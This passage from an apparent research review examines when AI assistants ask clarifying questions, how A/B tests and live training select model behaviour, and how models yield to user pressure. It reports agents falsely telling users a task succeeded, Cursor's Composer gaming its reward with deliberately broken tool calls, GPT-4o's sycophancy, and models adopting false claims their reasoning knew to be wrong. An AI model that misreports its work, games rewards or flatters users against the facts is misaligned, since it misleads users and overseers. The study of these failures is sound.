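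Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best overall of the eleven models. It completed 94.4% of the easy specified tasks and 70.8% of the hard ones, but only 44.2% of the tasks that depended on the user's preferences, where it asked an average of 0.4 questions per task. The researchers reviewed its failures on the preference tasks by hand and attributed 66.7% to insufficient clarification, 27.1% to satisfying only some of the user's preferences, and 4.2% to trouble operating the phone.

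This seems to conflict with *PersonaCUABench*, where agents mostly failed on things the user had told them. The results probably differ because *KnowU-Bench* deliberately leaves the deciding preference out of the request, while the web users in *PersonaCUABench* stated most of what they wanted. Asking also might not have fixed the failures attributed to a missing question. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many questions as Claude but completed fewer of the preference tasks.

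When Claude had no instructions, 60% of its failures came from acting when it should have left things alone, and another 20% came from wrongly doing nothing.

### Stopping before there is enough information

An assistant sometimes needs to ask more than one question. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MT-InfoSeek, a test made from 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. For most of the problems, the researchers can work out exactly which facts are missing and how many the model needs, a number they call k. For a patient with arm pain, for example, the missing facts might be where it hurts most, whether the fingers change color in the cold, and whether a finger clicks when it bends.

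The models rarely mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one, but they underestimated how much was missing. On logic problems that needed two more facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. They often stopped asking before they had enough information, and telling them how many facts were missing only slightly improved their choice of facts. They solved the logic problems when the researchers supplied all the missing facts, so their difficulty was in finding out what they needed, not in reasoning from it.

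The project's website, also titled *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, reports that models usually did better when they asked, read the answer and asked again than when they sent the same number of questions all at once. A bad first question did little harm if the next one was useful. In the medical problems, asking in the wrong order lowered accuracy even when the model eventually got every fact. So batching questions, which measures such as ClarEval's favor, can save turns but make the answer worse.

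A model that answers too soon may also struggle to recover. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete requests for code, database queries, mathematics and other work into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later says how many snowballs are needed and how fast they melt. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than when the models got the whole request at once. The models made assumptions about what was missing, proposed full solutions too early and then relied too heavily on them.

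This test doesn't measure how often a model asks. The simulated user keeps supplying details whether or not the model requests them, so a model could do well just by waiting. The researchers didn't tell the models that more details were coming. To check that splitting up the request had not lost information, they also gave models all the pieces in one message.

Newer models do somewhat better. Laban's team found a 33% drop when it tested models from GPT-5 onward, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* and found a drop in all of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137, Grok 4.5 lost 0.164 and the much older GPT-4o lost 0.193. These are differences in score, so they aren't directly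 comparable with the percentages.

The same study tested whether a model's own early replies cause the problem. The researchers replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks scored as right or wrong, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Early replies evidently hurt in some conversations and help in others. A premature answer can therefore do more harm than adding a turn to correct it, because it stays in the conversation and can mislead the model later.

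### Agents that work for hours

In a chat, the user is usually there to answer. An agent working through a long programming job may ask a question when the user has gone to lunch or to bed, and work stops if the rest of the job depends on the answer. This delay counts against asking in the ask-or-guess inequality, but a wrong guess also does more harm than in a chat, because the agent may build hours of work on it. Asking early, before there is much to redo, reduces both the delay and the harm. The agent can also continue with parts of the job that don't depend on the answer.

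Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study, *Measuring agent autonomy*. It also asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones, according to a summary by the company Darwin, *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* Asking more often on harder tasks is desirable, but the logs can't show how many questions it should have asked.

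Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information (21%) and to clarify vague requests (13%). People most often interrupted it to supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions). Claude Code might have learned some of that context earlier by asking, although users may not realize what the agent needs to know until they see it going wrong.

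The interruption rate was about 5% among newer users and 9% among experienced ones. jc-aiwiki attributes the difference to a change in how people supervise the agent. New users approve each action, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something matters. A low interruption rate can therefore reflect close supervision rather than smooth work.

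Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The fall in interventions alone would not show that the agent had improved, because interventions could also fall if the agent became better at hiding its mistakes or if users stopped checking.

Developers can also decide in advance how an agent should handle uncertainty. The software that runs the agents in *PersonaCUABench* blocks a sixth question and instructs the agent to decide for itself. According to Darwin, Anthropic trains Claude to recognize when it is uncertain and ask. OpenAI's rules allow its models either to ask or to decide for themselves.

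An agent can keep a long job moving by acting on a reasonable assumption, but the user can correct that assumption only if the agent honestly reports what it assumed and did. In one *PersonaCUABench* run, a user planning a trip didn't mention the year. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose 2025, the passenger form failed, and the agent told the user that checkout had been arranged. Across all nine agents, the final message misdescribed the outcome in 45% of the information runs that lost points and 26% of the action runs. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 12% and 14%, so the risk of letting an agent proceed depends heavily on the agent.

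Users often can't catch such errors from the message alone. In 56% of failed action runs, the simulated users believed the agent had done what they asked. That fell to 27% once they saw what had changed on the website. In some of these runs, the agent had stopped because the user asked it to, but users still thought the job was done in 46% of the other runs that lost points.

### Possible reasons for low asking rates

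A penalty on turns could explain why models ask so few questions, but so could several other factors, and none of these studies compares models that differ only in that penalty.

One explanation is preference training on single replies. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* (2025) supports the idea that training matters. It rewarded models for answering correctly and for not answering when they could not yet do so. On Laban's test, the trained models kept about 75% of their performance when requests arrived in pieces, compared with about 60% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

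Models may also fail to detect missing information. MT-InfoSeek suggests this, because models underestimated the number of missing facts even when they only had to state it and no conversation followed. A tendency to avoid extra turns can't directly explain this error, since the task took only one reply.

Agents may also ask rarely by design. A company may reasonably want an agent to search first and ask only when a mistake would be serious, so rare questions don't necessarily indicate a fault in training. The large differences between agents on identical web tasks suggest that developers' choices matter, but they don't show which choices are responsible.

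In *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked for confirmation in most of the runs where users wanted to review something first. This is weak evidence that they haven't simply learned to avoid extra turns, since such agents should also skip confirmations. They seem willing to ask when the user requests it, but much less likely to recognize on their own that they need to. A mild penalty on extra turns could still be affecting them, since a user's explicit request might outweigh it.

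## What product experiments have selected for

Companies often choose which candidate model to release by running an A/B test on real users, and that choice can affect how often the assistant asks questions. Published accounts describe experiments that favored more searches, more flattery and longer conversations. They also describe a system that began asking too many questions when it was trained on live users. None of these cases used turns to completion as the main metric.

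### How an A/B test picks a version

Suppose an airline's current assistant asks which booking a traveler means, and a new version guesses. The airline randomly assigns each traveler to one version, which the traveler keeps on every visit. It logs what travelers do and compares the two groups.

Before the test starts, the airline chooses a main metric, which might be the average number of turns per completed task, and guardrails, such as the completion rate and the number of complaints. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) calls the main metric the overall evaluation criterion.

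The test then runs for days or weeks. Kohavi and colleagues, who ran experiments at Microsoft, treat a week as the minimum because people behave differently on different days. Early results are unreliable. Even when a change has no effect, the result after one day has a 67% chance of falling outside the margin of error that applies at the end of a three-week test.

Finally, the airline checks whether the difference in the main metric is larger than chance would usually produce. If the new version did better and no guardrail got worse, the airline releases it.

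In practice, "no worse" means only that the test didn't detect a decline. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5,000 travelers use each version, and 25 report a wrong booking with the asking version and 35 with the guessing version. Reported mistakes are 40% higher with the guessing version, but the difference between such small counts could easily be chance, so that version passes the guardrail. A drop from 2.8 turns to 2.0 would be unmistakable in the same sample. The test is much better at detecting the benefit than the harm because every conversation has a length, while serious mistakes are rare.

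Delays make this worse. Let T be the length of the test and D the time a traveler takes to discover a mistake, both in days. If travelers arrive at a steady rate and the airline stops counting when the test ends, it can record at most this share of the mistakes:

(T − D) / T, or zero if D is longer than T

When travelers take ten days to notice a mistake, a two-week test catches at most 29% of the mistakes and a four-week test at most 64%. If they notice at the airport a month later, neither test catches any. A harm that appears after the test, or that the airline never logs, doesn't affect the release decision.

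Harm can also outlast a test. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug that gave one group of Bing users a very bad experience. Three months later, the group's usage still hadn't fully returned to its earlier level. The team learned this only because it kept monitoring the group.

Assigning each traveler to one version, instead of assigning each conversation separately, helps the airline count the turns spent repairing mistakes. If it adds up all of a traveler's turns during the test, a second conversation to fix a wrong booking counts against the version that caused it, and nobody has to link the two conversations.

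### Guardrails at Airbnb

*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Airbnb replaced a customer support assistant that handles millions of conversations a month. The team first ran real requests through both systems while customers saw only the old system's replies. They then gave the new system to a small share of users in an A/B test.

At most 1% of the new system's responses could be bad, at least 90% had to be correct, and 90% had to arrive within ten seconds. Another requirement limited how often the assistant could wrongly offer an action, such as a cancellation or a refund. One configuration matched the old system's overall accuracy at choosing actions but broke this limit, so Airbnb shipped a slightly less accurate one that stayed within it.

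In the replayed conversations, the new system scored 68.5 for style and tone, against 76.2 for the old one, and repeated itself more often. Airbnb measured both problems but set no launch threshold for either. It also set none for asking a question when the request was unclear.

In the live test, replies classed as "hard" escalations to a human fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, and "soft" ones from 9.56% to 2.49%. Yet the number of customers who reached a human stayed roughly the same. The share who solved their problem without human help rose by an estimated 5.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise. A team that looked only at the assistant's replies would have seen a large improvement that the outcomes didn't clearly confirm.

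### Worse search results and more queries

The best-known warning about counting interactions is a bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The bug gave users very poor search results, yet queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had made its share of all searches and its revenue per search two of their main long-term goals, so the bug looked like a success by those standards.

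Kohavi and colleagues explain that people searched again because the first results were useless, and clicked more advertisements because these had become relatively more relevant. They split the number of queries into three factors:

Queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. An A/B test fixes the number of users, so only sessions per user and queries per session can change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user normally has two sessions a month with three queries in each, making six queries. If bad results cut this to 1.9 sessions but raise the queries in each to 3.5, the total rises 11% to 6.65, even though the user has started to visit less often.

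Kohavi and colleagues recommend raising sessions per user, because satisfied people come back. Queries per session should fall, but only if users still complete their tasks, since a low number can also mean that they gave up. Turns to completion needs the same condition for the same reason.

Sessions per user works less well as the main metric for an airline's assistant than for a search engine. A traveler who comes back to fix a wrong booking adds a session, just like one who comes back because the service was good. A traveler with a ticket also has to deal with the airline, while someone using a search engine can switch to a competitor at any time.

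Longer conversations can also be better. *Leveraging Interesting Facts to Enhance User Engagement with Conversational Interfaces* (2024), a live test of a commercial voice assistant, added interesting facts to conversations that guided people through tasks. Conversations with the facts (150) were 37% longer on average than those without them (300) and received 40% higher ratings. Task completion and the number of repeat users each rose by 5%. The study counts the extra length as favorable because people in short conversations had often abandoned the task. A team trying to reduce turns would probably have rejected the change. The rise in completion is small for a sample of this size, though, so the clearest result is that users liked the facts.

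Faster assistants don't always get better feedback either. According to The Experimentation Edge, a podcast about product testing, Intercom's team deliberately slowed down Fin, its customer service assistant, and got more positive feedback. The suggested reason is that a short delay makes the assistant seem to be doing real work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the GPT-4o episode, approval ratings influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had also become an important measure for ChatGPT's product team, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

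OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o heavily on users' preferences. ChatGPT showed people pairs of responses millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. Early versions trained this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But users liked the model, so engineers kept relying on these preferences, even though some staff had warned that overusing them could make it unsafe.

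The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, so the new reward probably also pushed the model toward sycophancy.

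Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on some users. The measures included thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day.

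The company also had experts talk to each candidate before release, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them thought HH was slightly off. OpenAI's account and the Times's differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. The team thought HH tried too hard to prolong conversations and affirmed users in extravagant terms.

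OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so it had to weigh testers' impressions against good scores and favorable A/B results, and it went with the scores and A/B results. The testers were describing a fault that none of the metrics covered, so good results on those metrics did not address their concern. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were supposed to improve. That gives product teams reason to distrust their hunches about how a metric will change, but OpenAI's testers were not making that kind of prediction.

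The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising them too much. When asked in jest whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

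The previous version, called GG, was also too agreeable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The company kept GG to preserve its improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A/B tests also can't reveal a fault that both versions share equally, because they compare a candidate with the version already in use.

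Rare harms are hard to detect too. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, and the company would have to detect a change in that number. At the time, it wasn't searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but these cases weren't limited to the few days when HH was the default, and they don't show what HH itself caused.

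The episode is strong evidence that approval and return visits can favor a sycophantic assistant, but much weaker evidence about turn counts. A model that too readily prolongs conversations would probably do badly on a target for fewer turns, so that target might have counted against HH. But neither account reports how long HH's conversations were, and HH's agreeableness could have ended some disputes early. No one has published measurements of whether HH asked fewer clarifying questions or refused fewer requests.

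### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and to let more users test models before release.

In its fuller account, OpenAI promised to change how it decides whether to release a model. Problems with a model's behavior, including deception, unreliability and personality, could now block a launch even if the A/B results looked good. The company would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its experts' impressions, and sometimes offer an early version to volunteers. In effect, it added guardrails and let human judgment serve as one where no reliable metric existed.

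OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) described a goal close to task success. The company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and wrote, "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." It also said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness.

A goal of reducing time spent would discourage the prolonged conversation that HH encouraged, but on its own it could also discourage useful questions. For example, the same statement says that when someone asks whether to end a relationship, ChatGPT should not give an answer but ask questions and help the person weigh the options, which takes longer than saying yes or no.

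OpenAI still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to a product that is useful. GPT-5, the default model it released that month, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The public statements don't specify how OpenAI weighs return visits, task success and the new sycophancy tests against each other, so it's unclear which would take priority if they conflicted again.

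### Training on live users at Cursor

OpenAI used its A/B test to choose between finished models. Cursor goes further, using programmers' reactions to update its Composer model several times a day.

Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Software converts what users did into rewards, and the training system adjusts the model accordingly. Cursor then tests the updated model, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, it releases the update. The cycle takes about five hours, which is short enough that nearly all the training data comes from the version Cursor is about to update.

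Latency (the time users wait for a response) also fell by 10.3% in the A/B test mentioned earlier, in which more of Composer's edits survived and users sent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Surviving edits are probably a better sign of success than a thumbs-up, since programmers tend to remove code that doesn't work. But faulty code also survives if nobody notices the fault. Jackson and colleagues don't report the length of the test, the margins of error or the number of turns.

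Composer also learned to earn rewards without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail, because that removed the failure from the data. Discarding these examples was like averaging only over successful tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as bad results.

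The model asked too many clarifying questions for a similar reason. Suppose, for illustration, that an edit earns 1 point if the user keeps it and loses 1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns nothing. If p is the chance that the user keeps the edit, editing earns 2p − 1 on average, so asking is better whenever p is below one half, even if the answer would give the model no information. Jackson and colleagues blame a quirk in Composer's reward function that kept the incentive to put off edits from reversing, but they don't explain the details.

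Composer's developers want it to ask about ambiguous requests, so they could not penalize every question. They noticed the problem because they were tracking how often the model edited code. The same check would be less useful against over-compliance, because a model that stopped asking necessary questions would edit more often, which could easily be mistaken for higher productivity.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks harder to get away with, because users with real work to do will object. That holds for faults that users notice quickly. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so that feedback won't reflect a bug that surfaces a week later. The researchers expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

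### Live tests of clarifying questions

At least one company, China's Baidu, has published a live experiment that compared asking users clarifying questions with not asking. *A Transformer-Based User Satisfaction Prediction for Proactive Interaction Mechanism in DuerOS* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2022) describes the test, which used Baidu's voice assistant. If someone asked for the song "Show Me Love" and the system heard "show up", it would normally play the wrong thing. The researchers added a model that predicted whether the user would be satisfied with the planned response. When predicted satisfaction was too low, the assistant asked a question instead.

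They scored each question together with the response that followed it:

Score = satisfaction with the question × satisfaction with the next response

If the user accepts the question but the assistant still plays the wrong song, the score is 0. A needless question can also score 0 if it annoys the user.

For two weeks, 70% of users had an assistant that never triggered these questions. Three groups of 10% each had a different method for deciding when to ask. Expert annotators then rated 1,000 requests from each group, reading up to ten turns before and after each one:

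| When the assistant asked | Average satisfaction (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.654 |
| When handwritten rules predicted dissatisfaction | 0.662 |
| When an older neural network predicted it | 0.668 |
| When the new model predicted it | 0.684 |

The new model led the company to adopt questions, so a product experiment can select for asking when its metric gives credit for the result. But the best method beat no questions by only 3 percentage points, a gap that chance alone could produce with 1,000 requests in each group.

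In a follow-up, *Reward-Driven Interaction* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2025) split users evenly between that kind of model and an improved one. Satisfaction rose from 0.684 to 0.701, a difference that is again within the range of chance. Both groups got questions, so the test compared ways of choosing when to ask. Even the improved model identified only 38 of the 119 speech recognition errors in the sample, so the assistant still went ahead after most of them.

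Neither experiment reports turns to completion, and both used a voice assistant made of separate speech, search and response modules. No published live experiment appears to report both turns and task success while varying how often an assistant built on a language model asks questions.

Other product data are less informative. Intercom says some customers' resolution rates rose by as much as 17 percentage points after Fin began asking about vague requests instead of guessing, but it describes no comparison group, and the 17-point figure reflects the best results. Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020) studied 74.6 million displays of a panel in which Bing asked a clarifying question above the search results, in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*. Some wordings got several times as many clicks as others, and "What are you trying to do?" did far better than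 "Which ___ do you mean?"

Clicks were a poor guide to where a question was needed. People clicked on the panel about half as often when a query could mean entirely different things as when it was about one subject with several aspects. Zamani and colleagues suggest that the top search result often matched the most common meaning of an ambiguous query, so most people skipped the question. The few who meant something else may have needed it badly, but they would barely affect the average click rate.

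*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled online experiment that shows another problem a live test would face. The 180 recruited participants used an assistant for decisions such as choosing an apartment. Half answered two questions about their preferences before each recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation immediately. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement the assistant had received, for example by scheduling a lock installation too late.

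People who had answered questions were more satisfied and accepted 60% of the recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39%, and spent an average of 55 seconds reading, compared with 81. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the questions had made the recommendations fit people's preferences better. But among those who answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation with a fault in a part that the questions had covered, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. They also identified faults less often in the parts that the questions had covered.

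How a product team read these results would depend on its metric. If the team counted requests for changes after the recommendation, asking questions would look like an improvement, since these requests fell from 54 to 40 per 100 recommendations. Some of that drop, though, would come from people no longer noticing mistakes. Asking would look bad if the team counted every turn, because the questions added at least one exchange to every conversation and removed a request for changes from only about one in seven.

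## Pushback: whether agreeing ends conversations sooner

An objection can lengthen a conversation more than a clarifying question does, because the user may argue. A traveler who hears that changing a flight costs more than a new ticket might reply "that can't be right", and then the assistant has to explain the fare rules. Scoring assistants by turns or by reported effort therefore seems to reward agreement.

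Agreeing may not end conversations sooner, for two reasons. An objection that prevents a mistake also saves the turns needed to fix it. And an agreeable assistant may keep people talking, as some OpenAI staff feared the HH version of GPT-4o would.

The ask-or-guess calculation can be adapted to the first of these. Suppose an objection adds *a* exchanges on average and has a chance *v* of preventing a mistake. As before, *d* is the share of mistakes that users raise within the session the team counts, and *k* is the number of exchanges a repair takes. Objecting shortens the conversation when

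v·d·k > a

Suppose 60% of travelers who ask for such a change would regret it, and half of those listen to the objection, so v = 0.3. If a repair takes four exchanges and every mistake comes up in the session, objecting saves an average of 1.2 exchanges of repair. Objecting then shortens the conversation if it adds one exchange, but lengthens it if it adds two. If only half the mistakes come up, objecting saves 0.6 exchanges on average, so agreeing gives the shorter conversation in both cases.

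When a user repeats a mistaken claim more crossly, giving in ends the argument sooner than holding firm. A model rewarded for fewer turns might therefore learn to object once and then give in. But pushback doesn't always need an extra turn. If a change is easy to undo, the assistant can make it and point out the problem in the same message.

### The reward gap for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences makes a model agree more. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They consider messages in which the user states or implies something false. For each message, they compare the average reward for replies that agree with the average for replies that correct the user:

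Δ = average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting

If *p* is the share of replies that agreed before training and β is how strongly training favors high rewards, then for small β

change in p ≈ β · p(1 − p) · Δ

The sign of Δ determines whether agreement rises or falls, because β and p(1 − p) can't be negative. With invented values of p = 0.3, β = 0.5 and Δ = 0.4, agreement rises by about 4 percentage points. If Δ is −0.4 instead, it falls by about the same amount. When p is close to zero, agreement barely changes, so training has little agreement to amplify in a model that is confident of its facts.

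Under stronger training, average rewards are no longer enough to predict whether agreement will increase. High-reward replies count for so much that a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high rewards can increase agreement, even if the typical correction scores higher than the typical agreeing reply.

Shapira and his co-authors tested how often the gap favors agreement by adding a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge to the model's answer to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing replies did on roughly 30 to 40% of them.

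They then tested whether the gap predicts behavior using best-of-N, in which a model writes N replies to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N increased, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on prompts where the gap favored agreement and less often on the others. This is a fairly good test of the theory because the researchers had measured the gap on replies from a different model. A model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed more often than its counterpart trained without it.

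None of this involved counting turns, but the same reasoning shows what a turn penalty would do. If each exchange costs *c*, the gap becomes

Δ + c · (exchanges after a correction − exchanges after agreement)

A turn penalty therefore pushes a model toward agreement only if corrections make conversations longer. The same penalty encourages corrections if they shorten conversations. If raters favor agreement, a model can become sycophantic without any turn penalty.

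### What people prefer

Human preferences are a weaker source of sycophancy than this theory might suggest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human choices between replies. Chatbot Arena contains votes from users of a public website, HH-RLHF contains choices by paid workers, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. A language model placed each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and the researchers checked whether people had chosen the more agreeable one:

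| Dataset | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

People chose the more agreeable reply somewhat more often, but some of that agreement was deserved. When the user's factual claim was valid, they favored the more agreeable reply by about 14 points in the first two datasets. Agreement is more worrying when the user is wrong, and those results varied by dataset. On invalid claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators favored the less agreeable one by 2.3.

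Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support a simple story in which raters teach models to flatter. But a model could learn from the valid cases that agreement in general earns a reward. The scale also places clarifying questions between mild challenges and neutral replies, so some of the preference for agreeable replies may be a preference for replies without questions.

These results are compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues, who tested only prompts in which the user was mistaken. The average preference for agreement can be small even when agreement is preferred on a substantial minority of prompts.

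People seem to like being told they are right about their own quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an assistant that took one of these approaches.

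Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to return for similar advice. Endorsement made them more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Among those who received endorsement, 50% apologized or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with 75% of those who received disapproval. So a company that selects for ratings or return visits could end up with an assistant that gives worse advice.

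However, people don't always prefer an assistant that agrees more. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), about 1,500 people made decisions such as how to divide money between savings and shares. Before some decisions they chatted with an ordinary assistant, and before others with one instructed to make them feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. Participants found the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable. The ordinary assistant was already fairly agreeable, with 62% of its arguments favoring the user's initial leaning. People may prefer agreement to disapproval, as in the experiments on quarrels, without wanting more agreement than assistants already give.

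### How long models hold out

Several benchmarks test whether a model keeps its position when the user objects. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON Bench, which gives a model five rounds of conversation. Its main measure, Turn of Flip, is roughly how many rounds the model keeps its position, and Number of Flips counts how often it changes position.

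In the debate tests, the researchers told the model which side to defend, and the user repeated the same disagreement without giving reasons. GPT-4o kept its position for an average of 4.67 rounds, but for only 1.23 when a question rested on a stereotype that it had to notice and challenge without being told to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 4.47 rounds in the debates and 2.73 on the stereotype questions. Both models were much better at keeping an assigned position than at challenging a user's assumption unprompted.

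Hong and colleagues conclude that training a text predictor to be an assistant makes it more sycophantic, but their results are mixed. On the stereotype questions, the largest Llama model fell from 1.99 to 1.39 rounds after this training, while Gemma rose from 1.17 to 2.36.

SYCON Bench also can't distinguish firmness from stubbornness. *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark, points out that the users in SYCON's conversations never give a valid reason to change position. A model that ignored every argument would therefore get a perfect score.

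SycEval, another benchmark, tests whether a model changes its answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right, not how many rounds it lasts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a version using mathematical and medical questions. After the model answers, another language model writes a rebuttal with made-up evidence. The rebuttal argues for a wrong answer if the model was right, in which case switching is a regressive change, and for the right answer if the model was wrong, in which case switching is a progressive change.

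*PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) reports that the original SycEval study found an overall sycophancy rate of about 58%, but that most of the changes were progressive, meaning the model switched from a wrong answer to a right one. Pressure therefore led models into error much less often than the 58% rate suggests. Invented evidence is a poor reason to switch to a right answer, but the user still ends up better informed.

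Models can also defer without flattering anyone. PARROT's own test added a false expert opinion to multiple-choice questions. A medical question, for example, might include a statement from "an experienced physician" who was confident of a wrong option. GPT-4 adopted the expert's wrong answer 80% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 18%. GPT-5 did so only 4% of the time. Each question took one reply whether or not the model agreed, so GPT-4's deference didn't save any turns.

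Newer models do much worse when the pressure continues. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who believes something false, never accepts a correction and makes a new argument in each message. The conversation ends when the model asserts the false belief as its own view, or after 25 exchanges. These are the results for four commercial models:

| Model | Accepted a false fact within 5 exchanges | Accepted a false fact within 25 | Accepted a stereotype within 25 | Average exchange at which it accepted a false fact (25 if never) |
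|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% | 14.7 |

The figures for false facts include a few cases (2 to 8%) in which the model didn't initially give the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, which may have affected its own score. Even so, a five-round test would have missed many of the failures. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) similarly found that models increasingly adopted the user's view over ten rounds of rebuttals.

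Models that gave in had often not been persuaded. Tang and colleagues analyzed replies in which a model gave in and its reasoning was readable. In 50 to 89% of them, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that they detect metal, but gave in at the twelfth exchange. Its reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out.

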